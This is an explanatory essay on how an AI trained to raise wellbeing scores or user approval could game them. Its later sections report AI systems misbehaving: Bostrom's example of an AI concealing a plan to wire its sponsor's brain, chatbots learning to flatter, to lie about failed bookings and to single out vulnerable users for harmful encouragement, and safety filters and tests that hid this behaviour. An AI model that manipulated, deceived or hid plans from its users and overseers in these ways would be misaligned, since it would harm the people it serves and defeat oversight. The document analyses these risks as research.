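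For a hedonist, a sincere 8 is a false reading if the person's days are no more pleasant than before. Being satisfied with life usually feels good, but it is only one feeling among many. In a 2023 working paper with the same title as his article, Plant compares a hedonist who relies on life satisfaction alone to someone who thinks only happiness on Tuesdays matters. If Rosa thinks about her life as a whole for ten minutes a day, her new satisfaction makes about 1% of her waking hours more pleasant. The German study of unemployed people found a similar gap between judgements and feelings.

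On the simple life satisfaction theory, the same rise to 8 is a real gain of three points. A government that accepted this theory would have little reason to object if the AI left every flat damp and taught the tenants not to mind. In the earlier cost model, it would have to count as progress any influence that worked by changing people's standards. Desire theorists would have to decide whether losing an unmet desire is as good as fulfilling it.

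A government may not need to choose a theory to prefer the repair. Sen notes that one life is better than another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else. Repairing the flat would improve Rosa's sleep and health and give her something she wanted, with no loss to her on any of these theories, whereas lowering her standards would benefit her only on some of them. This argument is weaker when money is short, because persuasion might reach 1,000 tenants for the price of one repair. The government would then have to judge how likely persuasion is to do them any good.

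### Therapy and Stoicism

Many people try to change their own standards, and some pay for help. Stoic and Buddhist teachers encourage people to want less. Rosa believes she has failed because she doesn't own a house and her father did at her age, and a therapist might help her question that belief. If she then rates her satisfaction 7 instead of 5 while her flat is still damp, few people would call her answer corrupt.

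Elster calls the deliberate reshaping of one's own wants character planning, and thinks it can be rational in a way that the fox's change of mind is not. Colburn argues that the fox's reason for no longer wanting the grapes works only while it is hidden from him, whereas a Stoic knows why he stopped wanting wealth and still doesn't want it. He rejects the simpler explanation that the difference is whether the change is conscious, because people form most of their wants unconsciously, including ordinary hunger.

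*Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. Rosa's preferences would be incoherent if she said that damp didn't matter in her own flat but would never let her daughter rent a damp one. Looking for such incoherence is a useful check on a hasty change of mind, but a thorough campaign could make her equally relaxed about her daughter's flat.

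Consent is a more obvious difference. Rosa asked for therapy, knows roughly how it works and can stop going, whereas nobody asked her about the campaign. But consent can't be the whole answer, because parents and teachers shape children's standards without it. An influence can also make people approve of it. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. Of all her attitudes, this wish to be obedient may be the least her own. If Rosa approves of the campaign afterwards, her approval may likewise be one of its effects.

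Reversibility also matters, though people rarely get their old standards back on request. Someone who no longer minds the damp has little reason to want to mind it again, just as a patient whose therapy worked has little reason to want to feel like a failure again. But therapy usually leaves the patient with access to the facts and to other people's opinions, so she can reconsider. An AI that hid the repair grant would have taken that chance away.

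It also matters whether the person could have changed the thing they learn to accept. Elster opens his chapter with a prayer used by Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for serenity about what people can't change and "courage to change the things we can". Rosa loses nothing by accepting how her father's life compared with hers at the same age, because she can't change it. But accepting the damp means going without a dry flat that she could have if she applied for the grant.

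A therapist who cares only about money may still help Rosa, so the influencer's aim doesn't determine whether she is better off. But it does affect what the influencer will do when her satisfaction and her interests conflict. Suppose Rosa's partner hits her, and she rates her satisfaction at 8 because she thinks all marriages are like that. A good therapist would help her expect something better, and her rating might drop to 3 for a while. An AI that chose its actions to raise the survey average would do the same only if it predicted that her later ratings would more than make up for the drop. England's talking therapies show that human therapists also risk putting the measure ahead of the patient's interests when managers judge them by recovery rates.

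## Are faces, bodies and brains harder to manipulate than answers?

Rosa might tell an interviewer 8 because she is frightened, or because a campaign has changed what the number means to her. But she can't decide how much she sweats or how fast her heart beats, and few people could keep up a false smile all day. Measuring signals like these instead of survey answers makes it harder for Rosa to lie, but it gives much less protection against an AI that has to improve the signals and can act on her face, her body or her surroundings. Even when nobody interferes, most of these signals are only loosely related to how she feels.

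### Smiles

Researchers describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which lists visible movements of the facial muscles without interpreting them. In a "Duchenne" smile, the corners of the lips rise and the cheeks lift enough to wrinkle the skin beside the eyes. Many psychologists have taken this smile as a sign of real happiness. Human coders need weeks of training, so researchers also use software. On posed, well-lit photographs, the software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time. In a 2017 contest between 38 programs on less controlled pictures, accuracy fell below 83%. Newer programs may do better, but even perfect detection would not show what each smile meant.

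In a 2019 review of the evidence, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists concluded, "It is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*). One reason is that people smile at each other. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only a minority showed a Duchenne smile, 8 of 55 in one and 25 of 119 in the other. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

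Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results of many studies of whether people show the predicted facial expression when they feel an emotion, covering happiness and five other emotions. The average correlation between the intensity of an emotion and that of its predicted expression was 0.30, and they concluded that the two do not reliably occur together. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), concluded from the same figures that they do, noting that the association is larger than 76% of the average effects that earlier reviews had found in personality and social psychology.

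Both sides can be right because they apply different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for psychology, but it means that the expression accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the emotion, which is far too little to tell whether a particular person is happy. The link may be somewhat stronger for happiness than for most emotions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, happiness was one of only three emotions out of thirteen that actors portrayed with moderate consistency. But the actors were posing, and people produce the textbook face more often when they pose an emotion than when they feel it.

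Filming a million faces could average out much of the random error in a city's data, but not the bias that arises because people smile more in company. If the AI moved people from their homes into crowded shops, the cameras would record more smiles whether or not anyone enjoyed the trip.

### Reverse inference

Psychologists call the step from a signal back to its cause a reverse inference. Happiness may well make people smile, but that doesn't settle how often a smiling person is happy. The answer depends on three numbers: how often happy people smile (the hit rate), how often other people smile (the false-alarm rate), and how common happiness is to begin with (the base rate). The formula is:

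chance that a smiling person is happy = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ share of all people who are smiling

Suppose that at any moment 30% of the people in a town are happy, and 40% of the happy people and 10% of the others are smiling. Then 12% of the town is happy and smiling, and 7% is smiling without being happy. The chance that a smiling person is happy is therefore 12 ÷ 19, or about 63%.

| Place | Happy people | Happy people who smile | Other people who smile | Chance that a smiling person is happy |
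|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 30% | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| Hospital ward | 5% | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| Town after a smile campaign | 30% | 80% | 60% | 36% |

Smiles have the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in the ward as in the town, but fewer people in the ward are happy, so most of the smiles there come from unhappy people being polite. A camera tested in the town would badly overstate happiness in the ward.

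In the last row, an AI has persuaded shops to give a discount to anyone who smiles at the till. The share of people smiling rises from 19% to 66%, while the share who are happy stays at 30%. A smile is now only slightly better evidence of happiness than no information. The researchers' original hit rate was accurate for a town where people had no special reason to smile.

The same thing can happen to most bodily signals, because they are by-products of feeling. Rosa's experience influences her face and pulse, but anything else that moves the same muscles or slows her heart improves the score just as much. Beta blockers slow the heartbeat of a person who is still worried about the rent, and cosmetic injections can stop a miserable person from frowning.

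Recorded smiles would be a less misleading measure if smiling for the discount made people happier. Psychologists have tested this idea, known as facial feedback, many times. Coles (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Facial Feedback Literature*, found that the effects of expressions on felt emotion are "small and variable". A smile campaign might therefore make people a little happier, but far less than the camera data would imply.

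### Sweat, hormones, brain scans and posts

Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, which they do when they are excited, frightened or hot. Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, changes with breathing and fitness as well as stress. Cortisol, a hormone, rises under stress but also every morning. These signals are better measures of how aroused or strained a body is than of whether the person is enjoying the experience. Someone enjoying a roller coaster could produce readings similar to those of someone running from a dog.

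Reviews that pooled hundreds of experiments have found no bodily pattern that identifies any particular emotion. In angry people, for instance, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Individual brain imaging studies often find a pattern of activity that distinguishes anger from sadness or fear, but the pattern tends to differ from one study to the next. A wellbeing measure might only need to detect whether a feeling is pleasant, which is easier, but this would still leave out what a person thinks about their life as a whole.

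Even a very good brain marker would depend on people's answers. To find out which brain activity goes with happiness, researchers need to know when the people in the scanner are happy, and usually they have to ask. Errors in the answers carry over to the marker. Suppose the AI has already frightened tenants into saying 8, and engineers train a new brain measure on scans of those tenants labelled with their scores. The brain activity of frightened people would count as a sign of high satisfaction, and the measure would give the tenants high scores without anyone having to ask them.

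The words people post online are easier to collect than scans. Facebook once published a happiness index based on the positive and negative words in status updates. The index rose on national holidays, but in 2014 Wang, Kosinski and colleagues found no positive relationship between it and Facebook users' life satisfaction scores. People may write "happy Thanksgiving" even if they are dissatisfied with their lives. A platform's AI could also raise such an index just by suggesting cheerful phrases as people typed, or by showing gloomy posts to fewer readers so that people stopped writing them.

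Markers are most useful for people who can't answer questions, such as infants and some patients with severe brain injuries who are conscious but unable to speak or move. For them, a rough marker may be the only evidence there is. Rosa can talk, so a marker would be useful only if it added something to what she says.

### Hibbard's proposal

The idea of rewarding an AI for visible happiness is at least 25 years old. Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed it in *Super-intelligent Machines* as a way to make very capable AI safe. He distrusted fixed laws for robots because he imagined "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", and he wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result permanently into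 more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not.

Hibbard himself recognized that a machine maximizing average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. If three people have scores of 9, 8 and 1, their average is 6, but it rises to 8.5 if the third person dies. He later suggested counting the dead at the lowest possible value. If that value is 0, the death would instead lower the average to about 5.7.

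Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought the plan would fail for a different reason. He wrote that a drug could satisfy such a machine's goal, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" (quoted in Hibbard's 2003 mailing-list reply). Three years later, in a draft book chapter, he asked whether the machine would cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces.

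In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. Hibbard argued that Yudkowsky's scenario assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. He wrote that even the image recognition of 2006 could learn that difference, and that a far more intelligent machine would recognize human expressions better than people do.

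Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the drawings look like a foolish mistake only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. He cited the story, possibly a legend, of an army neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to detect cloudy days because of the photographs in its training set. A network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photographs. He also thought the error would stay hidden while the AI was young, because it couldn't yet manufacture tiny faces and nobody would get the chance to correct it. By the time it could, the frowns of a few billion people would count for little against the number of faces it could make.

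In 2008 he developed the argument in the essay *Magical Categories*. He accepted that a superintelligence could tell a drawing from a face, but worried about whether it would count the drawing as a smile. The smile of a person with severe facial burns also differs from the training examples, yet it should count, so noticing that a case is unusual doesn't determine how to classify it. He added that a machine able to distinguish smiles from happiness would make matters worse for Hibbard, because if its training had rewarded smiles, it could identify smiles, rather than happiness, as its goal.

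Hibbard was right about recognition. Today's image models can easily tell a cartoon from a photograph, and language models can discuss at length what makes people happy. But a machine can recognize happiness without aiming for it, as Yudkowsky argued. The tiny faces are only one guess about what the training would produce, and someone could reasonably doubt that guess but accept Yudkowsky's general point, which doesn't require a mistake that odd.

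### Hibbard's own correction

By 2004 Hibbard had changed the design. He told Yudkowsky that one part of the system should keep relearning what human happiness looks like, with people confirming or rejecting its judgments, while another part learned how to produce it. If the machine began to count drawings as people, real people would object and the first part would learn from its mistake.

Another member of the mailing list, Robin Lee Powell, replied that the machine could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that nobody would recognize such people as satisfied with their lives. He said that the people we see as satisfied in the long term are active, love someone, do meaningful work and have interesting conversations, and that the machine would recognize satisfaction by the same signs because it had learned them from us. Powell still objected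 that he cared about what people say they want, while Hibbard's machine was designed only to make them happy.

Hibbard's reply is better than it may seem, because it replaces a single signal with a whole way of living, which is much harder to counterfeit than a smile. But it relies on people keeping their present idea of a satisfied life, and the machine can change that too. Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) still rejected the argument about smiley faces but acknowledged that the AI would earn the most reward "by modifying humans" so that they were easier to satisfy.

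That error is more relevant to wellbeing policy than the tiny faces, because it can happen even if the AI classifies everything correctly. The AI could correctly identify how satisfied every tenant in Rosa's district is and still have a reason to lower their expectations.

### Frozen smiles and electrodes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known examples of this kind of failure in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called it perverse instantiation, which Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* explains as an AI achieving its final goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. John Danaher recounts one example in an article for the IEET, a technology ethics institute. Programmers who give an AI the goal of making people smile may picture it telling jokes, but it could also paralyse everyone's facial muscles in a permanent smile.

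An AI whose goal is happiness itself would gain nothing by paralysing people's faces into smiles. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a book extract, describes an AI whose goal is to please its project's sponsor. At first it can do this only by being useful, for example by answering questions, making money and being delightful company, and the sponsor is more pleased as it becomes more capable. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would please the sponsor more. If it isn't yet powerful enough to get away with this, it hides the plan until it is.

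A frozen smile involves no pleasure, so the score is false on every theory of wellbeing. But if the electrodes worked as Bostrom supposes, the sponsor would feel wonderful, and a hedonist would have to count that as a gain, at least while it lasted. Anyone who objected would have to appeal to what the sponsor wanted, or to everything else in life that he could no longer do.

Bostrom's story also implies that a long record of good results would be weak evidence of safety. If the sponsor had checked his happiness every month, he would have seen it improve steadily as the AI helped him in the ways he intended, until it found a more effective method. How soon a real AI might find one depends partly on what electrodes can do to people, which doctors know something about.

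### What stimulation does to people

Surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and, more rarely, severe psychiatric illness. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose doctors stimulated the brain near the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward. The patient smiled only on the side of the face opposite the active electrode and became euphoric. Both effects ended when the doctors switched off the current.

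Stimulating other parts of the brain with electric current can produce a smile without amusement. Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues (2006), in *Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation*, describe a patient who smiled and laughed when they stimulated the right cingulate gyrus, but found nothing funny. At low voltages the smile appeared on one side of the face, and at higher voltages it spread to both. A camera-based measure would have recorded happiness in both patients, incorrectly in the second.

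Doctors who adjust deep brain stimulators already face this question. According to *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, a smile or a burst of mirth might help them find the best electrode and current, although nobody knows how well such effects predict recovery. The paper warns that the current may produce these emotional signs directly. A doctor who always chose the setting with the broadest smile could therefore make the patient smile without treating the disorder.

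*How Happy Is Too Happy?*, a 2012 paper by the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues, discusses a 33-year-old man with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. The science writer Lone Frank retells the case in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* The man had come to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. His obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety had improved, and Synofzik was looking for the best voltage. At each setting, he asked the man to rate his wellbeing and his anxiety from 1 to 10.

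| Voltage | Wellbeing | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man broke into a huge smile and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which left his happiness and anxiety roughly normal and drained the $5,000 battery more slowly. The next day the man asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that people's moods need room to rise and fall so that good events can still feel good. The man went home, came to a few check-ups at most, and then disappeared.

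An AI scored on the man's ratings would have chosen 4 volts. Synofzik and his colleagues objected to raising someone's happiness this way because nobody had shown that it benefited the patient, it could do serious harm, and it was expensive, but they did not think it was wrong in itself. Their reasons were good ones for a doctor in 2012, but they could weaken as the technology improves. One afternoon's ratings from one patient also don't show whether 4 volts would have felt as good after a month.

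A case published in 1986 suggests how much harm can result when people control their own brain stimulation. A middle-aged American woman had an electrode for chronic pain and found stimulation at nearly full power erotic. Over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, neglected to wash, and spent whole days pressing the button. She developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Her family finally made her seek help.

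### Wanting and liking

People can want something intensely without enjoying it much, so the woman's choice of the stimulation over everything else in her life doesn't prove that she felt enormous pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge first separated wanting from enjoyment in experiments with rats. *Can they Feel?*, a paper on pleasure in patients who can't communicate, explains that he uses "liking" for the pleasure a reward gives and "wanting" for the motivation to get it, which may be unconscious. The two usually go together, but they depend on different processes in the brain.

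Dopamine mostly affects wanting rather than pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge describes studies in which L-DOPA, a drug that produces surges of dopamine, did not raise people's ratings of pleasure. In studies of L-DOPA and amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge predicted how much people wanted more of the drug, but was a poor predictor of how much they liked it. A device that used dopamine to measure happiness would therefore be measuring something closer to craving.

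In the most famous human case, it is unclear whether a man who repeatedly stimulated his own brain enjoyed it. The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a 24-year-old man, patient B-19, a button that stimulated electrodes in his brain. Heath was trying to cure him of depression and of being attracted to men. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 pressed the button some 1,500 times in a three-hour session, about once every seven seconds, and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath wrote that the stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. But according to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, B-19 kept pressing although he expressed no delight in the sensations, and Heath wondered whether he was just bad at putting his feelings into words.

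Nobody can now establish what B-19 felt, but *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, an early paper on such experiments, gives reason not to assume it was pleasure. It found that patients would stimulate some brain regions very often for other reasons, so counting the presses alone could not have shown which patients were enjoying themselves.

Every marker based on what people do has this problem. If an AI used how often Rosa opened an app as a sign that it made her happy, the AI could raise that number by making her crave the app. Her behavior would be sincere, as B-19's was. The only simple way to find out that she no longer enjoyed the app would be to ask her, which relies on the kind of answer the marker was supposed to replace.

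### Would a combination cost more to fake?

If each signal has a different weakness, an AI might find it harder to corrupt several at once. How much harder depends on how the signals are combined. Suppose the government scores each person from 0 to 10 on survey answers, smiles and heart rate, and everyone starts with the same score on all three. The AI can add a false point to a person's survey score for £5, to their smile score for £2 and to their heart-rate score for £3. Improving the person's life enough to add a real point to all three costs £400.

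If the government averages the three scores, the AI can add three points to the smile score for £6, which raises the average by one point. That is £1 more than corrupting the answers alone would cost. If the government counts only the lowest score, the AI has to raise all three, which costs £10. This is twice the cost of corrupting the answers alone, but still one fortieth of the cost of a better life.

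Combining signals helps more when corrupting one makes another worse. An AI that threatens Rosa's district may get her to answer 8, but it will probably also make her tense and sleepless. If the AI needs people to be physically calm as well as to give high answers, threats stop working and it has to find a gentler method. This is a benefit because threats are among the most harmful ways to raise a score.

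Requiring several signals to agree helps least when one action moves them all at once. In Synofzik's patient, stimulation at 4 volts produced a rating of 10, a huge smile and no anxiety within a few minutes. A committee that required self-report, facial expression and stress to agree would have approved the setting that his doctor rejected. Drugs might do something similar more cheaply. Agreement between the signals would then be good evidence that the person felt happy, but not that their life was otherwise going well.

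Individual body signals might be harder to fake than survey answers, but measuring them continuously gives the AI much more data for learning how to influence them. Asking 1,000 people one survey question a year produces 1,000 answers. If the same people wore wristbands that took a reading every minute, they would produce more than 500 million readings a year, and the AI could see almost at once which message, price or piece of music changed each person's pulse.

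Markers may therefore be more useful when the AI gains nothing by improving them. If Rosa's answers rose to 8 while her sleep and stress stayed as bad as before, an auditor would have a reason to visit her flat. The auditor would need to visit because such a gap can arise without manipulation, like the one between life satisfaction and daily feelings in the German study of unemployed people.

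## What do present AI systems do when trained on people's approval?

No developer has reported training an AI to raise a country's life satisfaction. The nearest large-scale test comes from chatbots, which companies often train partly on users' approval. Users can rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer can use those ratings as reward.

An approval rating covers far less than a life satisfaction score. Suppose Rosa asks a chatbot about the damp in her flat, and it agrees with her that the landlord is a crook. She might click thumbs-up and still rate her life satisfaction at 5 when an interviewer asks that evening. She is rating only one reply, and she does so before she can find out whether it helped.

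Approval ratings and wellbeing reports both come from people whom the AI can influence, and both stand in for a benefit that is harder to measure. AI is already trained on approval at a very large scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from spring 2025, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that the company trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If such training teaches chatbots to please people without helping them, an AI trained on wellbeing reports could similarly learn to raise the reports without improving wellbeing. But chatbot ratings can't show how quickly a national wellbeing average would become unreliable.

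### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings and collected new conversations with the updated version. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

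They tried four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- **Bookings.** Users asked for a flight or something similar, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.
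- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more of them went ahead.
- **Politics.** Users asked questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with them, however extreme they were.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot had shown little of it outside the advice and politics settings.

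In these first tests, every user rewarded bad replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from their descriptions and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sound advice. At first, the descriptions hinted that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

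An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable. Sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 40% of the vulnerable users and 80% of the others. For harmful encouragement, the rates are 90% and 10% respectively.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up from 980 other users | Thumbs-up from 20 vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 784 | 8 | 792 |
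| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 784 | 18 | 802 |

The third approach gets the most approval. The developer would see the approval rate rise from 79.2% to 80.2%, which would look like a small improvement. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't prove that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. But an auditor who relied on an AI's explanations of its own wellbeing programme might find that they expressed concern for the public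 whether or not the programme was helping people.

### Safeguards that backfired

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, this had little effect on the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. But it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the harmful behavior was decreasing.

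The second was to have another language model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to manipulate users into not making them, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A traveller would eventually discover a false confirmation, but might never realize that the chatbot had raised doubts about the trip to avoid admitting an error.

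Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect what the chatbots had learned. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained therapy chatbot scored about the same as the original on these tests.

These results depend on how the researchers programmed the simulated users. They chose settings where they expected problems, and acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic because users who took the harmful action then had a good experience. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long because training on longer ones was unstable.

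Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior. Williams and colleagues didn't test their chatbots on real people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

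OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If thumbs count for a quarter of the reward, the frank reply wins by 7.25 to 6.75. If they count for half, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5, even though the main signal still scores it lower.

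Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that might have explained why. Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

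This is the clearest known case in which a company took users' approval as evidence that a model was good and then found that the model wasn't. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs data caused the flattery, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also didn't publish any measurement of the update's effect on users' wellbeing. The quick reversal is only somewhat reassuring, because flattery this obvious is easy for people to notice and complain about. The selective encouragement in the therapy experiment would have been much harder to spot.

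### Why people reward flattery

People tend to approve of a chatbot that takes their side, even when its support makes them less willing to put things right with someone else. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took their side 51% of the time.

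Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomized experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other half got a non-sycophantic one.

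In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other version, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The effects on people's judgment were larger in the imagined disputes. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI instead of a human, but it influenced them just as much.

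People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the difference between the versions must have caused these effects. But each experiment compared support with criticism, so some of the effect may have come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiments measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not their wellbeing or whether they later made up with the other person.

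A similar pattern appears in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They called this disempowerment potential. AI models read and classified the conversations to protect privacy.

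Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 cases. At least moderate potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Claude usually distorted people's views by agreeing with what they already believed, for example by answering "CONFIRMED" when they suspected that someone was spying on them. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

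In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

This part of the evidence is correlational. People who rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and some may sincerely want an AI to decide things for them. The ratings are also likely to miss later regret, since a person whose AI-written message ended a friendship may never go back to change the thumbs-up. This gap is consistent with how approval could mislead an AI in training, but it also means nobody knows how many of these people ended up worse off.

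High ratings don't always come from flattery. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared advice from AI models with the most popular advice on Reddit, in two studies with 210 participants. They ranked the AI advice higher overall, as well as for effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o, the model behind the withdrawn update, beat OpenAI's newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Developers may therefore find it hard to remove flattery without losing something people value. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that users complained when their chatbot was too affirming and again when it became cold.

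### Does following the advice help?

Even without flattery, people might like a chatbot's advice and follow it without becoming better off. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomized trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes asking GPT-4o for advice about their health, career or relationships. A control group spent the same time talking to it about their hobbies. The researchers measured wellbeing before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later. Their measure combined several questionnaires, including one from the ONS, into a single score.

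About 76% of the people who had asked for personal advice later said they had followed it, including 62% of those with the most serious problems. Yet at the follow-up, the advice group's wellbeing was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies (estimated difference −0.02 on the combined score, plausible range −0.07 to 0.04). Straight after the conversation, the advice group had scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem.

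People who followed the personal advice improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 at the follow-up. In the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies also improved more than those who didn't, by 0.17. Without the control group, a company might have taken the first figure as evidence that its advice worked. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow any advice and to feel better later, or they may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

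Some participants got advice from a chatbot that had information about them, including their answers to earlier questions. They followed the advice slightly more often (78% against 74%) and had slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up than people who got impersonal advice. Personal information therefore made the advice more useful or less upsetting, but the people who got it still had no higher wellbeing than those who chatted about hobbies.

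The trial is good evidence that one conversation of this kind makes little lasting difference on average. It doesn't show that AI advice is useless, because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, and a short talk about hobbies might itself do some good. It is also only weak evidence that AI advice is safe, because the researchers filtered out harmful replies and didn't study people in crisis or people who talk to a chatbot every day. Without the filter, though, only about 1% of participants would have seen a harmful reply.

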